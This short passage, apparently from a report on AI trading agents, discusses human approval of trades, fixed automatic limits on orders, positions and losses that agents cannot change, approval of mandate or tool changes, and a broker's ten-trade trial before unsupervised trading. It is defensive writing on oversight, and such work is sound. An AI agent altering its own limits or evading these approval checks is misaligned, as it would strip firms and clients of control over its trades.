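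A firm can justify having a person approve each trade when an agent proposes a few large trades a day, but not when it trades constantly. Both kinds of agent need automatic limits on their orders, positions and losses, and neither should be able to change those limits. A person should also approve any change to an agent's mandate or to the tools it can use, since one change may affect thousands of later orders.

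A firm may want to relax human approval once an agent has performed well. Interactive Brokers requires a client to approve at least ten of the agent's trades, of $100 or more each, over two weeks before the agent can trade alone. This gives the client some practice, but an agent that gets all ten trades right could still be wrong as often as a quarter of the time. The broker's limits on the separate account are more reassuring because they still apply after the trial ends.
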